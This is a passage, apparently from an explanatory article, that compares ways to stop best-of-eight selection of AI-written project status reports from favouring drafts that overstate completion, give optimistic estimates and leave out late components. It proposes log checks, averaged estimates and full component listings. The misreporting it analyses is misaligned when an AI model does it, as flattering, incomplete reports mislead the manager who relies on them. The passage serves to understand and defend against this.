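| Caution, if the draft looks ordinary | About 15% | About +7 points | About 50% |
| Figures hidden from the evaluator | 15% | 0 points | 50% |
| Log check on every draft, then best of eight | 1.6% | +7 points | 50% |
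| Fresh estimate after the choice | 15% | 0 points | 50% |
| Second call argues against the winner | May expose it | May supply a lower figure | May name the late components |
| Full record and a note to the manager | She sees that other drafts disagree | She can use the average | She sees what the draft left out |

Weaker selection reduces all three problems but solves none. The log check and the fresh estimate each nearly or fully remove one problem and don't affect the others. The company would therefore do better with several specific changes than with one general one.

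The company could require every draft to give the status of all ten components, so that the model no longer chooses which three to describe. A script could check each claim of completion against the test logs before the evaluator sees the drafts. The program could print the average of the eight estimates instead of the winner's own figure. This average would be unbiased and typically within about two points of the truth. The evaluator could then still choose the clearest draft. None of these changes requires extra drafts, but if the engineers' logs are wrong, all eight drafts and the script will repeat the error.
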